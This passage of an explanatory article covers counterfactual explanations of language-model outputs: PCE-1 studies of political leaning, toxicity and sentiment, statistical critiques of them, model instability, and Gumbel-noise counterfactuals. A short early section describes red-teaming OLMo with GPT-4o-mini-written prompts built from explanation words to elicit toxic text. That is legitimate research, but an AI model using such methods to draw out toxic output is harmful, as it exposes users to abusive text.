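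The worst prompts differed between the models. The prompt "A Florida teacher was suspended last month for forcing a" led to toxic text in 24 of OLMo's 100 runs and in none of Llama's. Masking "forcing" reduced OLMo's count to 1, and masking "for" reduced it to 0. Another prompt, ending in "band of merry Trump-", led to 27 toxic texts from Llama and 3 from OLMo.

Goethals and colleagues then tested whether explanations could help with red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, write new prompts around five given words. They drew the words for one group of prompts at random from the explanations, and the words for the other group from the full text of the worst prompts. OLMo then continued both groups of prompts.

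In the sentiment study, the prompts were long passages that began with "Finish the following story", and the elements were whole sentences. Goethals and colleagues rated the continuations with a standard sentiment analyser, reversed the ratings so that higher numbers meant more negative text, and averaged them over ten runs. The threshold was 0. One passage parodied an argument about rights by applying it to dog ownership. OLMo's continuations of it scored 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. Masking two sentences, which called it immoral to infringe on dog ownership and to use coercion against a person's dog, lowered the score to 0.00.

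Goethals and colleagues tested whether this knowledge was useful by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the sentences identified in the explanations. As a control, they had it paraphrase the same number of random sentences.

### Which differences are larger than chance

The follow-up tests all used OLMo. A difference between two groups is convincing only if it is large compared with its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary across repeats of the test with new samples. By a common rule of thumb, the difference should be at least about two standard errors. The standard errors below are calculated from the spreads that Goethals and colleagues report.

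| Test | Results | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning articles from headlines rich in the 20 words and from random headlines | 49.8% and 38.3% | 11.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Right-leaning articles from the rich headlines before and after adding synonyms | 49.8% and 31.4% | 18.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Toxic texts from prompts built on explanations and on the worst prompts | 3.0% and 2.3% | 0.7 points | 2.1 points, with 100 prompts per group |
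| Negativity after paraphrasing random sentences and those in explanations | 0.31 and 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.05, with 100 prompts per group |

The two political differences pass easily. The table treats the figures that Goethals and colleagues label "SD" (standard deviation) as standard errors, because only that reading matches their reported p-value of 0.008 for the first difference.

The first comparison shows that the 20 words help to predict which headlines will lead to right-leaning articles. It doesn't show that the words themselves are responsible, since headlines that mention Netanyahu or the IMF also differ from random ones in subject. The synonym test is better evidence because it keeps the subject roughly the same. But it has no control group in which ChatGPT replaced 20 other words, so part of the fall might come from rewording in general. Goethals and colleagues also point out that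 the reworded headlines scored below the random ones, but this is weaker evidence because the difference is 6.9 points with a standard error of 4.0.

The toxicity result is much less certain. Goethals and colleagues describe 100 samples for each method. If that means 100 prompts and the reported spreads are spreads between prompts, the standard error is three times the 0.7-point difference, which would need about 3,500 prompts per group to reach two standard errors. Even the rise from the overall rate of 0.6% to 3.0% would be only about one and a half standard errors. The test seems to have involved more than 100 texts per group, because 100 yes-or-no ratings can't give 2.3%. Repeated runs of the same prompts would make each prompt's rate more precise but would not show how the method does on new prompts.

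In the sentiment test, the original prompts had an average score of 0.39. Paraphrasing random sentences reduced it by 0.08, and paraphrasing the sentences in the explanations reduced it by 0.11, so nearly three quarters of the improvement did not depend on the explanations. One reason, Goethals and colleagues suggest, is that chatbots tend to write in a positive tone and so make whatever they paraphrase more cheerful. Another may be that the study used only prompts that had scored as negative, some of which probably scored high by luck. If the 0.39 comes from the same runs used for the selection, the average would probably have fallen somewhat in new runs even without paraphrasing.

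Goethals and colleagues do not give the number of prompts in this test. With the reported spreads, around 1,100 prompts per group would be needed for the remaining difference of 0.03 to reach two standard errors, though fewer might be enough if both methods started from the same prompts. The control was also imperfect, since the randomly chosen sentence was also in an explanation in 31.6% of cases. Correcting for that overlap would widen the difference to roughly 0.04, which is still small.

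There is good evidence that PCE-1 found words associated with how the political classifier labels OLMo's articles. The other two tests do not show that its explanations are better guides than simpler methods.

### Comparing the new response with the original

A method called CELL starts from the response the user received. It makes small changes to the wording of the prompt and looks for a version whose response is less preferable than the original or contradicts it. Like PCE-1, it only needs to query the language model, but it scores how the new response relates to the original one rather than rating each text by itself.

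Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take a certain painkiller on an empty stomach, and it says no. If it says yes when "on an empty stomach" is changed to "after a meal", the two responses contradict each other, and the empty stomach explains the original answer. A toxicity or sentiment classifier would probably miss the change in advice, since both answers can be equally polite. To find it, PCE-1 would need a scoring classifier that recognises whether a text advises against taking the painkiller.

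CELL's edits also produce a prompt that someone could plausibly have written, whereas PCE-1's underscores leave gaps. But an explanation based on one response depends on how typical that response is. If the chatbot would say yes to the original question in nine runs out of ten, and the user happened to get a no, almost any edit will appear to reverse the answer. A PCE describes what a prompt tends to produce, so an unusual response affects it less, but it is also less useful for explaining a particular response.

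Methods that assign importance weights to parts of a prompt face the same choice about which differences count. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) use the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns an output text into a number. Some scalarizers compare the meanings of the new and original texts by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring the angle between the two embeddings. Another uses a model to classify whether one text follows from the other. A third kind measures how probable the original text would be given the changed prompt, which requires access to the language model's probabilities.

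With any of these scalarizers, Monteiro Paes and colleagues' method first finds the sentences that matter most and can then break them down into phrases or words. In tests on summaries and on questions about a passage, they found that different scalarizers could give similar explanations, depending on the model and the task. Some that used only the output text came close to those that used the model's probabilities. However, people who compared the explanations considered some more faithful than others that had looked similar in the automated tests.

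Rauba and colleagues generate a set of responses from both the original prompt and a changed version, rather than relying on a single original response. They use embeddings to compute the similarities between pairs of responses to the original prompt, and between responses to the original and responses to the changed prompt. If the edit has no effect, these two groups of similarities should look alike. To find out how large a difference chance could produce, Rauba and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the responses between the prompts and recompute the difference. If few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, the edit probably had an effect.

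With this test, no one has to specify a property such as toxicity or political leaning in advance, but the test can detect only differences that the embeddings capture. Two answers that recommend 5 and 50 milligrams of a drug might have very similar embeddings. Rauba and colleagues therefore stress that a negative result does not prove that the two prompts produce the same range of texts. A positive result shows that the meaning of the responses changed, but not how. A PCE is better suited to a company that wants to know why its chatbot produces toxic text.

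### Explaining two models as one

A counterfactual explanation of an ordinary classifier concerns a single model, but a PCE concerns the text generator and the scoring classifier together. Masking a word can therefore lower the prompt score in two ways. The generator may write a different kind of text, or it may write text that is no better but that the scoring classifier rates lower. The prompt score alone is not enough to tell which happened.

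Some results in the political study may reflect the classifier's associations rather than a slant in Llama's writing. For the headline "FAA is investigating Boeing for apparent missed inspections on 787 Dreamliner", PoliticalBiasBERT labeled all ten of Llama's articles right-leaning, and masking "Dreamliner" reduced the number to 0. It also labeled all ten right-leaning for a headline about the IMF's growth forecast. It seems at least as likely that the classifier associates some kinds of business news with right-leaning outlets as that Llama gave a story about aircraft inspections a conservative slant every time. When comparing the two models, Goethals and colleagues suggest that Llama's language may simply be closer to what the classifier treats as right-leaning. They assume that a good enough scoring classifier exists, and note that this depends on the property being scored.

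For rare behaviour, even a fairly accurate classifier can mislead. Let r be the true share of toxic texts, h the share of toxic texts that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless texts that it wrongly calls toxic. The share it reports is then

q = r · h + (1 − r) · f

Suppose 2% of the texts are toxic, and the classifier catches 80% of them but also flags 4% of harmless texts. It then flags 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.04, or about 5.5%, of all texts. This is above a threshold of 5%, although more than two thirds of the flagged texts are harmless. If masking one word removes all the toxic texts, the flagged share falls to 4%, which is below the threshold, so the word counts as an explanation. Masking a different word might leave the toxic texts as they are but steer the stories away from a subject that causes false alarms. If the classifier then flags only 3% of harmless texts, the flagged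 share falls to about 4.5%, and this word also counts as an explanation.

The classifier in the toxicity study flagged only 0.6% of OLMo's texts, so its average rate of false alarms can't have been much higher than that. But false alarms may be concentrated in texts on certain subjects. An article about a teacher suspended for forcing a pupil to do something might describe abuse without being abusive, and a classifier could flag it by mistake. Reading a sample of the flagged texts would show how often this happens. Rating the same texts with a second classifier, trained on different data, would also help, because an explanation that depends on one classifier's quirks is unlikely to hold for both.

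Sometimes a person wants to explain the language model and the classifier together. If a company's software blocks every text that its toxicity classifier flags, including those flagged by mistake, an explanation that includes the classifier's errors accurately describes why users get no answer. But it is misleading as an explanation of what the language model writes.

The threshold also affects which prompts receive an explanation. In the political study, a headline that produced five right-leaning articles out of ten received no explanation, because five did not exceed the threshold. For a headline that produced six, a word would have counted as an explanation if masking it reduced the number to five. A difference of one article could therefore decide whether a headline needed an explanation or whether a word provided one. With a threshold of three, more headlines would have received explanations,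 but each explanation would have been harder to find.

For a few headlines above the threshold, PCE-1 found no explanation. All ten articles Llama wrote for a headline about the Israeli government's vote to close Al Jazeera leaned right, but the search returned nothing. Goethals and colleagues suggest that when no change to a prompt makes a difference, the cause is probably the model, not the wording. An unsuccessful search is weak evidence of that, because PCE-1 may have reached its 60-second limit before it tried the right combination of words.

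## The assumption of a stable model

A counterfactual explanation compares a model's outputs for two inputs, so it is informative only if the model behaves the same way both times. A lender may replace its model between explaining a decision and receiving the next application. A text generator may give a different answer to the same prompt a second later, even if nobody has changed the model.

### Advice that expires

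Suppose the applicant with 13 points gets the $10,000 raise and applies again a few months later with 15. If the lender has meanwhile raised its passing score to 16, it will refuse the applicant again.

Barocas and colleagues describe retraining as routine. Lenders retrain when the economy changes, as in a recession, and when borrowers behave differently. Lenders' own explanations can change how borrowers behave. If a lender tells thousands of rejected applicants that a savings account would have helped, many of them will open one. A savings account is then a weaker sign that someone will repay, and a retrained model may give it less weight.

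Wachter and colleagues proposed a legal remedy, which Barocas and colleagues report without endorsing. The law would treat a counterfactual as a promise, so an applicant who made the recommended change would get the loan even if the model had since changed. This would move the risk to the lender, which in a recession might have to lend to people it now expects to default. Lenders would probably respond by adding an expiry date or asking for more than the minimum change.

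Advice can also fail because the applicant's circumstances change, even if the model stays fixed. A minimal counterfactual is right at the decision boundary, so a small setback is enough to undo it. An applicant who reaches exactly $60,000 and then loses $1,000 of overtime pay drops to 14.8 points. Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, propose estimating how large a setback each feature could plausibly suffer. These estimates define a box around each counterfactual, and the search favours counterfactuals whose boxes contain few or no points that lead back to a refusal. If the model's shape is unknown, the search can't check every point in a box and has to sample some of them.

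In tests on five data sets, Virgolin and Fracaros found that ordinary counterfactuals often failed after a setback. Recovering could take much more effort than the original advice had implied, and was sometimes impossible. Taking setbacks into account during the search made recovery much easier. A safety margin of this kind can also protect against small changes to the model. With an income of $65,000, the applicant would have scored 16 and also passed under the new rule.

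### Equally accurate models with different advice

Often several models fit the same data about equally well, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. The lender's rule counts income double and requires 15 points. Another rule might count years in the job double instead and require 13. If the five earlier applicants' incomes and years are paired in the order given, the lender would refuse the first three and approve the other two under either rule, so these data give no reason to prefer one. But the changes the new applicant would need to make to be approved depend on which rule the lender uses.

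| Applicant's situation | Distance from now | Lender's rule (15 to pass) | Rival rule (13 to pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 and 3 years (now) | 0 | 13, refused | 11, refused |
| $60,000 and 3 years | 0.5 | 15, approved | 12, refused |
| $50,000 and 5 years | 1 | 15, approved | 15, approved |
| $70,000 and 5 years | 2 | 19, approved | 17, approved |

The nearest counterfactual under the lender's rule is the only one that fails under the rival rule. The counterfactual in the last row is the farthest away, but it matches an earlier applicant whom both rules approve.

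*On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) compares "sparse" methods, which look for the smallest change, with a "data support" method, which looks for the smallest change that leads to a realistic combination of features. Because of this extra condition, the realistic counterfactual can never be closer to the original input than the sparse one, but Pawelczyk and colleagues expected it to remain valid more often when the model changed.

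They tested this on two sets of credit data. Give Me Some Credit has 10 features per person, and HELOC has 23 features and 8,291 complete records. For each set, they found counterfactuals for one model and ran them on other models with similar error rates (within about five percentage points). Some tests used models of the same type as the original, and others switched between linear models and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

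The data support method's counterfactuals carried over best in nearly every test, though on HELOC they did slightly worse when moved from a random forest to linear models. The overall rates depended heavily on the dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, roughly half or more of the counterfactuals carried over in every test. But when Pawelczyk and colleagues tested counterfactuals for a linear HELOC model on random forests, only about 4% to 14% carried over, judging by the scale of their chart. An applicant who followed one of these counterfactuals would usually have been refused again by a random forest of similar accuracy.

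The data support method's advice was more durable but required larger changes on both data sets. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured these changes by how many percentiles a person had to move on each feature. Late payments in Give Me Some Credit show why the changes were larger. Most people whom the model correctly approved had paid on time, and the method's counterfactuals followed this pattern. One of the sparse methods often left a person's late payments as they were, which kept the change small but produced a counterfactual unlike most successful applicants.

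These tests used models trained on the same data. Lenders usually add new data when they retrain, so their advice may become invalid sooner than the transfer rates suggest.

### Replacing a language model

Many companies use a language model hosted by a provider, and the provider decides when to replace it. Once the provider replaces the model, a stored PCE describes a model that is no longer in use. Nothing in the explanation shows whether it also holds for the new version.

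In their political study, Goethals and colleagues ran the same headlines through Llama and OLMo, and the results give a rough idea of what could go wrong. Llama wrote more than five right-leaning articles out of ten for 81 of the 82 headlines in the published results, but OLMo did so for only 32. For the other 49, someone who switched from Llama to OLMo would have been left with stored explanations of behaviour that OLMo did not show. The list probably exaggerates this difference, since Goethals and colleagues seem to have picked headlines on which Llama scored high.

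The two models shared at least one single-word explanation for 22 of the 32 headlines. Llama had 84 single-word explanations for these headlines, and 41 of them were also on OLMo's list. Some of the remaining 43 might have worked for OLMo too, because the search stopped after five explanations. Successive versions from one provider are probably more alike than two models from different organisations, so more explanations may still work after an ordinary update, but a company can't assume that any particular one will.

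A stored explanation is of little use without a record of the model version, the temperature, and how the search hid words. The record should also name the version of the scoring classifier, because an update to the classifier can change a prompt's score even if the generated texts stay the same. Keeping the texts allows a reader to check which of the two models has changed. The provider could come closest to Wachter and colleagues' promise by keeping the old version available.

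### The same prompt with different answers

A single version of a language model can still produce varied texts. In Goethals and colleagues' dog-story example, GPT-2 wrote both positive and negative stories whether or not the prompt contained "horrible". Removing the word only shifted the distribution of sentiment, making very negative stories less common.

Suppose 70% of the stories a model writes are negative when the prompt includes "horrible", and 40% are negative when it doesn't. Someone who gets a negative story, deletes the word and runs the prompt again has a 60% chance of getting a story that isn't negative. But rerunning the original prompt would have given them a 30% chance of the same result. One run of each prompt is not enough to separate the effect of deleting the word from the effect of running the model again.

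The output can still vary when the temperature is set to zero, even though that setting should remove this variation. Goethals and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Atil and colleagues on the non-determinism of supposedly deterministic settings. One cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right. It gets 1.00, because rounding removes each small number in turn. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. Servers that process many users' requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how busy they are. This rarely matters, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then be different.

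Even perfectly repeatable responses would not reveal how strongly the model favors one answer over another. At temperature zero, a prompt with a 51% chance of a response starting with "yes" and a prompt with a 99% chance both produce "yes" every time. A change that lowers the first prompt's chance to 49% looks like a complete reversal, although people who use the model at a higher temperature would hardly notice it.

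### How often chance produces an explanation

The PCE-1 algorithm deals with this variation by scoring a batch of texts for each version of the prompt, but batches vary too. Suppose a prompt leads to right-leaning articles 70% of the time, and masking a word has no effect. If fewer than 5 right-leaning articles out of 10 count as success, the probability q that a word passes by chance is

q = Σ (10 choose k) · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 4

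This comes to 4.7%, which seems tolerable. But the algorithm tests every word in the prompt. With ten words, the probability that at least one of them passes is

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 38%

The result is worse for prompts closer to the threshold. It is also worse if exactly five articles are enough, as is true of about 40 of the explanations that Goethals and colleagues published.

| True share of right-leaning articles | Largest number that counts as success | One word passes by chance | At least one of ten words passes |
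|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 of 10 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 70% | 5 of 10 | 15% | 80% |
| 60% | 4 of 10 | 17% | 84% |
| 60% | 5 of 10 | 37% | 99% |

If no single word passes, PCE-1 tests pairs of words. Ten words make 45 pairs, and each pair is another chance of a false explanation. In the first row of the table, testing all the words and pairs would raise the probability of at least one false explanation from 38% to 93%, if the search ran to completion.

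The scores of the words that pass are also misleading. Each masked prompt in the first row produces 7 right-leaning articles on average, but the lowest of ten such counts averages 4.7. Because the search ranks words by these counts, the words at the top of the list tend to be those whose counts were low by chance, and their apparent effects tend to shrink in new runs.

### More texts and fresh texts

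The most direct remedy is to use larger batches. The standard error of a share p measured on m texts is √(p(1 − p)/m). When p is 70%, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points with 10 texts and 4.6 with 100. The next table again assumes that masking has no effect and that fewer than half of the texts must show the property.

| Texts per batch | One word, true share 70% | Ten words, true share 70% | One word, true share 60% | Ten words, true share 60% |
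|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7% | 38% | 17% | 84% |
| 50 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 5.7% | 45% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | under 0.01% | 1.7% | 16% |

Even 100 texts are too few to judge reliably a prompt close to the threshold. In the toxicity study, where the threshold was 5 in 100, an unchanged prompt with a true rate of 6% would produce 5 or fewer toxic texts about 44% of the time. Several of the prompts that Goethals and colleagues explained had a measured rate of exactly 6%.

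Larger batches also waste computation, because most of the extra texts test words that would have failed anyway. Screening every word with a small batch and then running a new batch only for those that pass takes fewer texts. In the 70% example, about one word in twenty needs the second batch on average. A false explanation has to pass both batches by chance, so its probability falls from 4.7% to 0.2% for one word and from 38% to 2.2% for ten. At a true share of 60%, the risk for ten words falls from 84% but is still 24%, so the second batch would need to be larger.

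The second batch has to consist entirely of new texts, because adding them to the original ten would keep the chance results that got the word through the first round. Goethals and colleagues tested their 20 highest-ranking words on headlines they had not yet analysed, but this checked the list as a whole and could not confirm the explanation of any one headline.

Requiring confirmation also discards some real explanations. If masking a word truly lowers the share from 70% to 40%, the word passes one batch of ten 63% of the time, but two in a row only 40% of the time.

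### Correcting for the number of words

Another remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard for each word by dividing the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false explanation at 5% or less across ten words, each word may have at most a 0.5% chance of passing by luck. In the 70% example with batches of ten, this lowers the limit from 4 right-leaning articles to 2.

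The correction is practical only with larger batches, because with so few texts the stricter limit would miss most real effects. A word whose masking lowers the true share to 40% would pass only 17% of the time. With 50 texts per batch, the corrected limit is 25, and the same word would pass 94% of the time.

These limits assume that the true share for the original prompt is known. Usually it is only estimated from another batch of texts, which has its own error. A shuffle test takes both errors into account. Suppose the original prompt gives 7 right-leaning articles out of 10 and the masked prompt gives 4. The test pools all 20 labels and deals them out at random, ten to each prompt. In about 18% of the possible deals, the original prompt gets at least 7 of the 11 right-leaning labels. A fall from 7 to 4 is therefore weak evidence that masking had any effect, even though it crosses the threshold.

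The headline about RFK Jr. and Trump, for which each model wrote 8 right-leaning articles, has ten words, so each word needs a p-value of 0.5% or less. The p-value is the share of deals with a difference at least as large as the real one. For OLMo, a fall from 8 to 0 has a p-value of 0.04%, and a fall from 8 to 1 has a p-value of 0.3%. All five of OLMo's explanations meet the threshold, including the puzzling word "to". Chance is therefore an unlikely reason for the effect of "to", though the underscores may still have caused it. Llama's only single-word explanation, "RFK", lowered the count from 8 to 3. This fall has a p-value of 3.5%, which would be enough for a single test but not for ten.

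Even this test makes the explanations look slightly better than they are. The search starts only if the original prompt scores above the threshold, so the 8 may be partly luck. Drawing a new batch from the original prompt as well would remove that bias.

### Testing the whole distribution

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar's test also appears in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024). The test shuffles responses and compares their embeddings instead of a classifier's labels. It reports a p-value and an effect size, which measures how far the distribution of responses has moved, and it makes no assumption about the shape of that distribution.

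The p-value and the effect size measure different things. With 10,000 texts per prompt, a fall from 70% to 68% is about three standard errors, so the p-value would be tiny even though few people would care about the difference. With 10 texts per prompt, a large effect may have an unconvincing p-value. A PCE needs both a small p-value, to show that the change is real, and an effect large enough to move the prompt score across the threshold.

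The test also depends on the embeddings. Rauba and colleagues assume that the same text always gets the same embedding. They also assume that if people consider two pairs of texts equally similar, the distance between embeddings is the same for both pairs. If a provider replaces the embedding model, effect sizes from before and after the change cannot be compared unless someone embeds the old texts again.

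A company that has kept its old texts can also use the test to find out whether an update has changed the language model's behaviour. It compares stored responses to a prompt with new responses to the same prompt, so that only the model version differs. If the distribution of responses has changed, the company needs to run the search for explanations again. If the test finds no difference, the stored explanation may still no longer hold, because the new version could respond differently to the masked prompt. The company should therefore run the comparison on both prompts.

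## Comparing two prompts with the randomness or the text held fixed

Batches of texts show what a model tends to write after each of two prompts. But a person may want to ask about one particular text, such as a chatbot's answer that its favourite colour is blue.

One way to compare two prompts is to run the changed prompt with the same random draws as the original, so that only the prompt differs. Another is to keep the original text fixed and compare the probability of each token under the two prompts.

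### Reusing the random draws

An ordinary sampler doesn't define what "the same draw" would mean once the probabilities have changed. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, independently proposed the same definition. It relies on a known method of sampling, the Gumbel-max trick, which gives every token v in the vocabulary its own random number g(v) and picks the token with the largest value of

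ln p(v) + g(v)

Here p(v) is the probability the model assigns to token v. The numbers g(v) are called Gumbel noise, and a computer can produce each one by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating −ln(−ln u). With this noise, each token is chosen with probability exactly p(v), so every text is as likely as it would be under ordinary sampling. All of the randomness is now in the noise, which can be held fixed while the prompt changes.

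Suppose the answer is a single token. The original prompt gives Blue a probability of 0.6, Red 0.3 and Green 0.1, and the changed prompt gives Blue 0.3, Red 0.6 and Green 0.1.

| Noise for Blue, Red, Green | Prompt | Sum for Blue | Sum for Red | Sum for Green | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, −0.3 | original | −0.31 | −0.70 | −2.60 | Blue |
| 0.2, 0.5, −0.3 | changed | −1.00 | −0.01 | −2.60 | Red |
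| 1.5, 0, 0 | original | 0.99 | −1.20 | −2.30 | Blue |
| 1.5, 0, 0 | changed | 0.30 | −0.51 | −2.30 | Blue |

With the first set of noise, Blue won narrowly, so changing the prompt turned the answer to Red. With the second, Blue's random number was so high that Blue still won at half its original probability. Sampling from the changed prompt with fresh noise would give Blue only 30% of the time.

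How often would an answer of Blue have stayed Blue? To win both times, Blue has to beat each rival under the prompt that favours that rival more. Writing p′ for the probabilities under the changed prompt, the chance of this is

1 / Σᵥ max(p(v)/p(Blue), p′(v)/p′(Blue)) = 1 / (1 + 2 + 1/3) = 0.3

Blue wins 60% of the time under the original prompt, so half of those answers would have stayed Blue.

### Stories and museums

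Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and ends up alone. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model continue from there. With new random draws, the new story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original random draws, it matched the original word for word for more than a sentence, but it ended happily, with Maeve reunited with her lost love. Deleting "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words of the story.

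For these draws, the captain's name affected the ending and "trusty" hardly mattered. Other draws might give the opposite result, so this doesn't mean that stories about Maeve usually end more happily. The comparison also weakens as the texts diverge. Each noise value is tied to a position in the text, so if the new story has one extra word, every later word is chosen using noise that originally applied to a different word.

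Shared noise can also reveal patterns across many texts. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama invent census records for 114 people with non-zero incomes. The median income was the same for men and women, but when they changed each person's sex and reused the noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Independent draws would show the same average effect, because reusing the noise doesn't change the distribution of outputs under either prompt, but measuring it would take more texts. In the colour example, shared noise more than halves the number of pairs of answers needed to measure the fall in Blue's share to a given precision.

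To reuse noise, Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator before each token and recreate the noise from it later. Ravfogel and colleagues instead infer noise that could have produced an existing text. At each position, they draw a value for the chosen token's sum of log-probability and noise, then draw the other tokens' sums on the condition that they are lower. Subtracting the log-probabilities leaves the noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so this method yields a range of possible counterfactuals instead of one.

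Ravfogel and colleagues used it to study changes to a model, not to a prompt. They edited GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. The original model generated a sentence saying that the museum was established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre. With noise inferred from that sentence, the edited model generated one saying that it was established in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. The edit was supposed to change only the city. They suggest that the other changes are either side effects of the edit or the result of associations the model already had between places and people.

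### Counterfactual stability

Holding the Gumbel noise fixed makes some changes of answer impossible. The sampler picks the token with the largest sum, which is also the token with the smallest (−ln u)/p(v). This value acts like a random finishing time in a race, and doubling a token's probability halves its time. If Blue finished first under the original prompt, and the changed prompt multiplies Blue's probability by at least as much as Red's, then Red can't overtake Blue.

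This property is called counterfactual stability. If the model originally produced token a, then token b cannot replace it whenever

p′(a)/p(a) ≥ p′(b)/p(b)

In the colour example, the ratios are 0.5 for Blue, 2 for Red and 1 for Green. A Blue answer could become Red or Green, a Green answer could become Red but not Blue, and a Red answer would always stay Red.

Chatzi and colleagues value stability because it keeps the new text close to the old one, which suits a user who likes most of an answer and wants to alter a few words. In their test on 2,000 questions, with two changed tokens per answer, reusing the noise produced continuations closer to the originals than drawing fresh noise did. This was also true when the sampler considered only the most likely tokens, a common setting that removes the guarantee of stability.

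Ravfogel and colleagues rely more on precedent. Since the 1920s, psychologists have modelled a choice as adding random noise to each option's score and picking the option with the highest total. Independent noise terms can reproduce a language model's probabilities only if they follow the Gumbel distribution. This justifies using Gumbel noise only for someone who already accepts that model of choice.

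### Beckers's objection

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that the choice of noise is only a convention, because a model's probabilities don't determine what it would have answered to a different prompt with the same random draw. Suppose a model answers "yes" 40% of the time to one prompt and 50% of the time to another. A sampler could draw a whole number from 1 to 10 and answer "yes" to the first prompt on 1 to 4 and to the second on 1 to 5. Every "yes" to the first prompt would then have stayed "yes" under the second. Another sampler could use 6 to 10 for the second prompt instead, and every "yes" would have become "no". Both samplers give the same probabilities for each prompt, so no number of runs could distinguish them.

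Less contrived samplers also give different counterfactual answers. A standard one draws a number between 0 and 1, then goes down the vocabulary adding up probabilities until the total reaches that number. When the number is reused, the result depends on the order of the vocabulary. The table shows what an original answer of Blue would have become.

| How the changed prompt gets its answer | Blue | Red | Green |
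|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Same Gumbel noise | 50% | 46% | 4% |
| Same single number, order Blue, Red, Green | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Same single number, order Blue, Green, Red | 50% | 33% | 17% |

The last three rows all satisfy counterfactual stability in this example, so stability doesn't settle the matter either.

Beckers argues that the default should be to draw new randomness for the second prompt. People who use a language model think of its sampling as truly random, and on that view the answer to one prompt carries no information about what the draw would have been for another. Using the computer's actual random number generator instead would have odd results, because if the generator starts from the time of day, the counterfactual answer to another prompt depends on when someone asked.

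Beckers also argues that a preference for similar outputs is unwelcome in counterfactual explanations, because it can hide important prompt changes. In the colour example, the changed prompt turns Blue into another colour 70% of the time with fresh draws but only 50% of the time with shared noise. A search for prompts that change the colour at least 60% of the time would miss this one if it used shared noise.

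But the 70% is partly chance, because rerunning the original prompt would also give a colour other than Blue 40% of the time. With shared noise, the original prompt always returns the original answer, so the whole 50% is due to the change. Beckers's default keeps the original answer if the prompt is identical, but makes a fresh draw after any change, however trivial. Adding a comma that left every probability the same would therefore replace Blue with another colour 40% of the time. The objection that Gumbel noise is a convention seems stronger than the objection that it hides important changes, provided that anyone who uses fresh draws compares them with reruns of the original prompt.

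For those who want stability without noise, Beckers proposes removing the tokens that stability rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. This works with any sampler, but it distorts the averages. If the original answer was Blue, the method removes nothing and gives Blue a 30% chance, but if it was Red or Green, the method rules Blue out. Over all original answers, Blue would come up 18% of the time, although the model gives it 30% under the changed prompt, which Gumbel noise reproduces.

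### Comparing meanings instead of tokens

Keeping the same token doesn't always preserve the answer. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) study language models that choose actions in an environment such as a text-based game. In one case, an agent meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion and options 1 and 3 are cautious.

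Suppose the agent's probabilities for options 1, 2 and 3 are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in the woods and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in the jungle. Option 2 gains the most, so counterfactual stability guarantees that an agent that picked it in the woods would pick it again in the jungle. If option 2 is hiding from a bear in the woods and facing a lion in the jungle, an agent that hid from the bear would be certain to face the lion, although in a fresh run it would do so only half the time.

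Pona and colleagues avoid this by labelling each action with its meaning, such as "cautious" or "courageous". They infer the noise behind the observed meaning, apply it to the meanings available in the new situation, and then choose among the actions that have the resulting meaning. In this example, the agent acts cautiously 70% of the time in the woods and 50% of the time in the jungle. With the same Gumbel noise for the two meanings, an agent that had been cautious in the woods would stay cautious in the jungle 71% of the time, so the chance that it faces the lion falls to 29%.

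The labels can come from people, from a classifier trained on known categories, or from a second language model that finds its own categories. Pona and colleagues tested the method on two writing tasks:

- In the first, they altered GPT2-XL's internal representations so that it would write biographies of women instead of men, and checked whether the person's profession stayed the same.
- In the second, they replaced the last token of a prompt taken from a Reddit comment, and checked whether the continuation expressed the same emotion.

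The table gives the share of cases in which the most probable label changed.

| Task and model | Source of the labels | Abstract counterfactuals | Token-level counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | trained classifier | 4% | 40% |
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | second language model | 12% | 38% |
| Comments, GPT2-XL | trained classifier | 2% | 32% |
| Comments, GPT2-XL | second language model | 27% | 54% |
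| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | trained classifier | 5% | 37% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | second language model | 41% | 67% |

These large differences are not surprising, because the method uses the original label to generate the new text and the test checks whether the label is the same. They show that the method does what Pona and colleagues designed it to do, but not that it predicts an agent's behaviour better. Beckers's concern about similarity also applies here, since a method that tends to preserve the emotion is poorly suited to finding which words affect it. Pona and colleagues did prove that their counterfactuals, averaged over the noise, match the model's actual behaviour in the new situation.

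### Scoring the same text under both prompts

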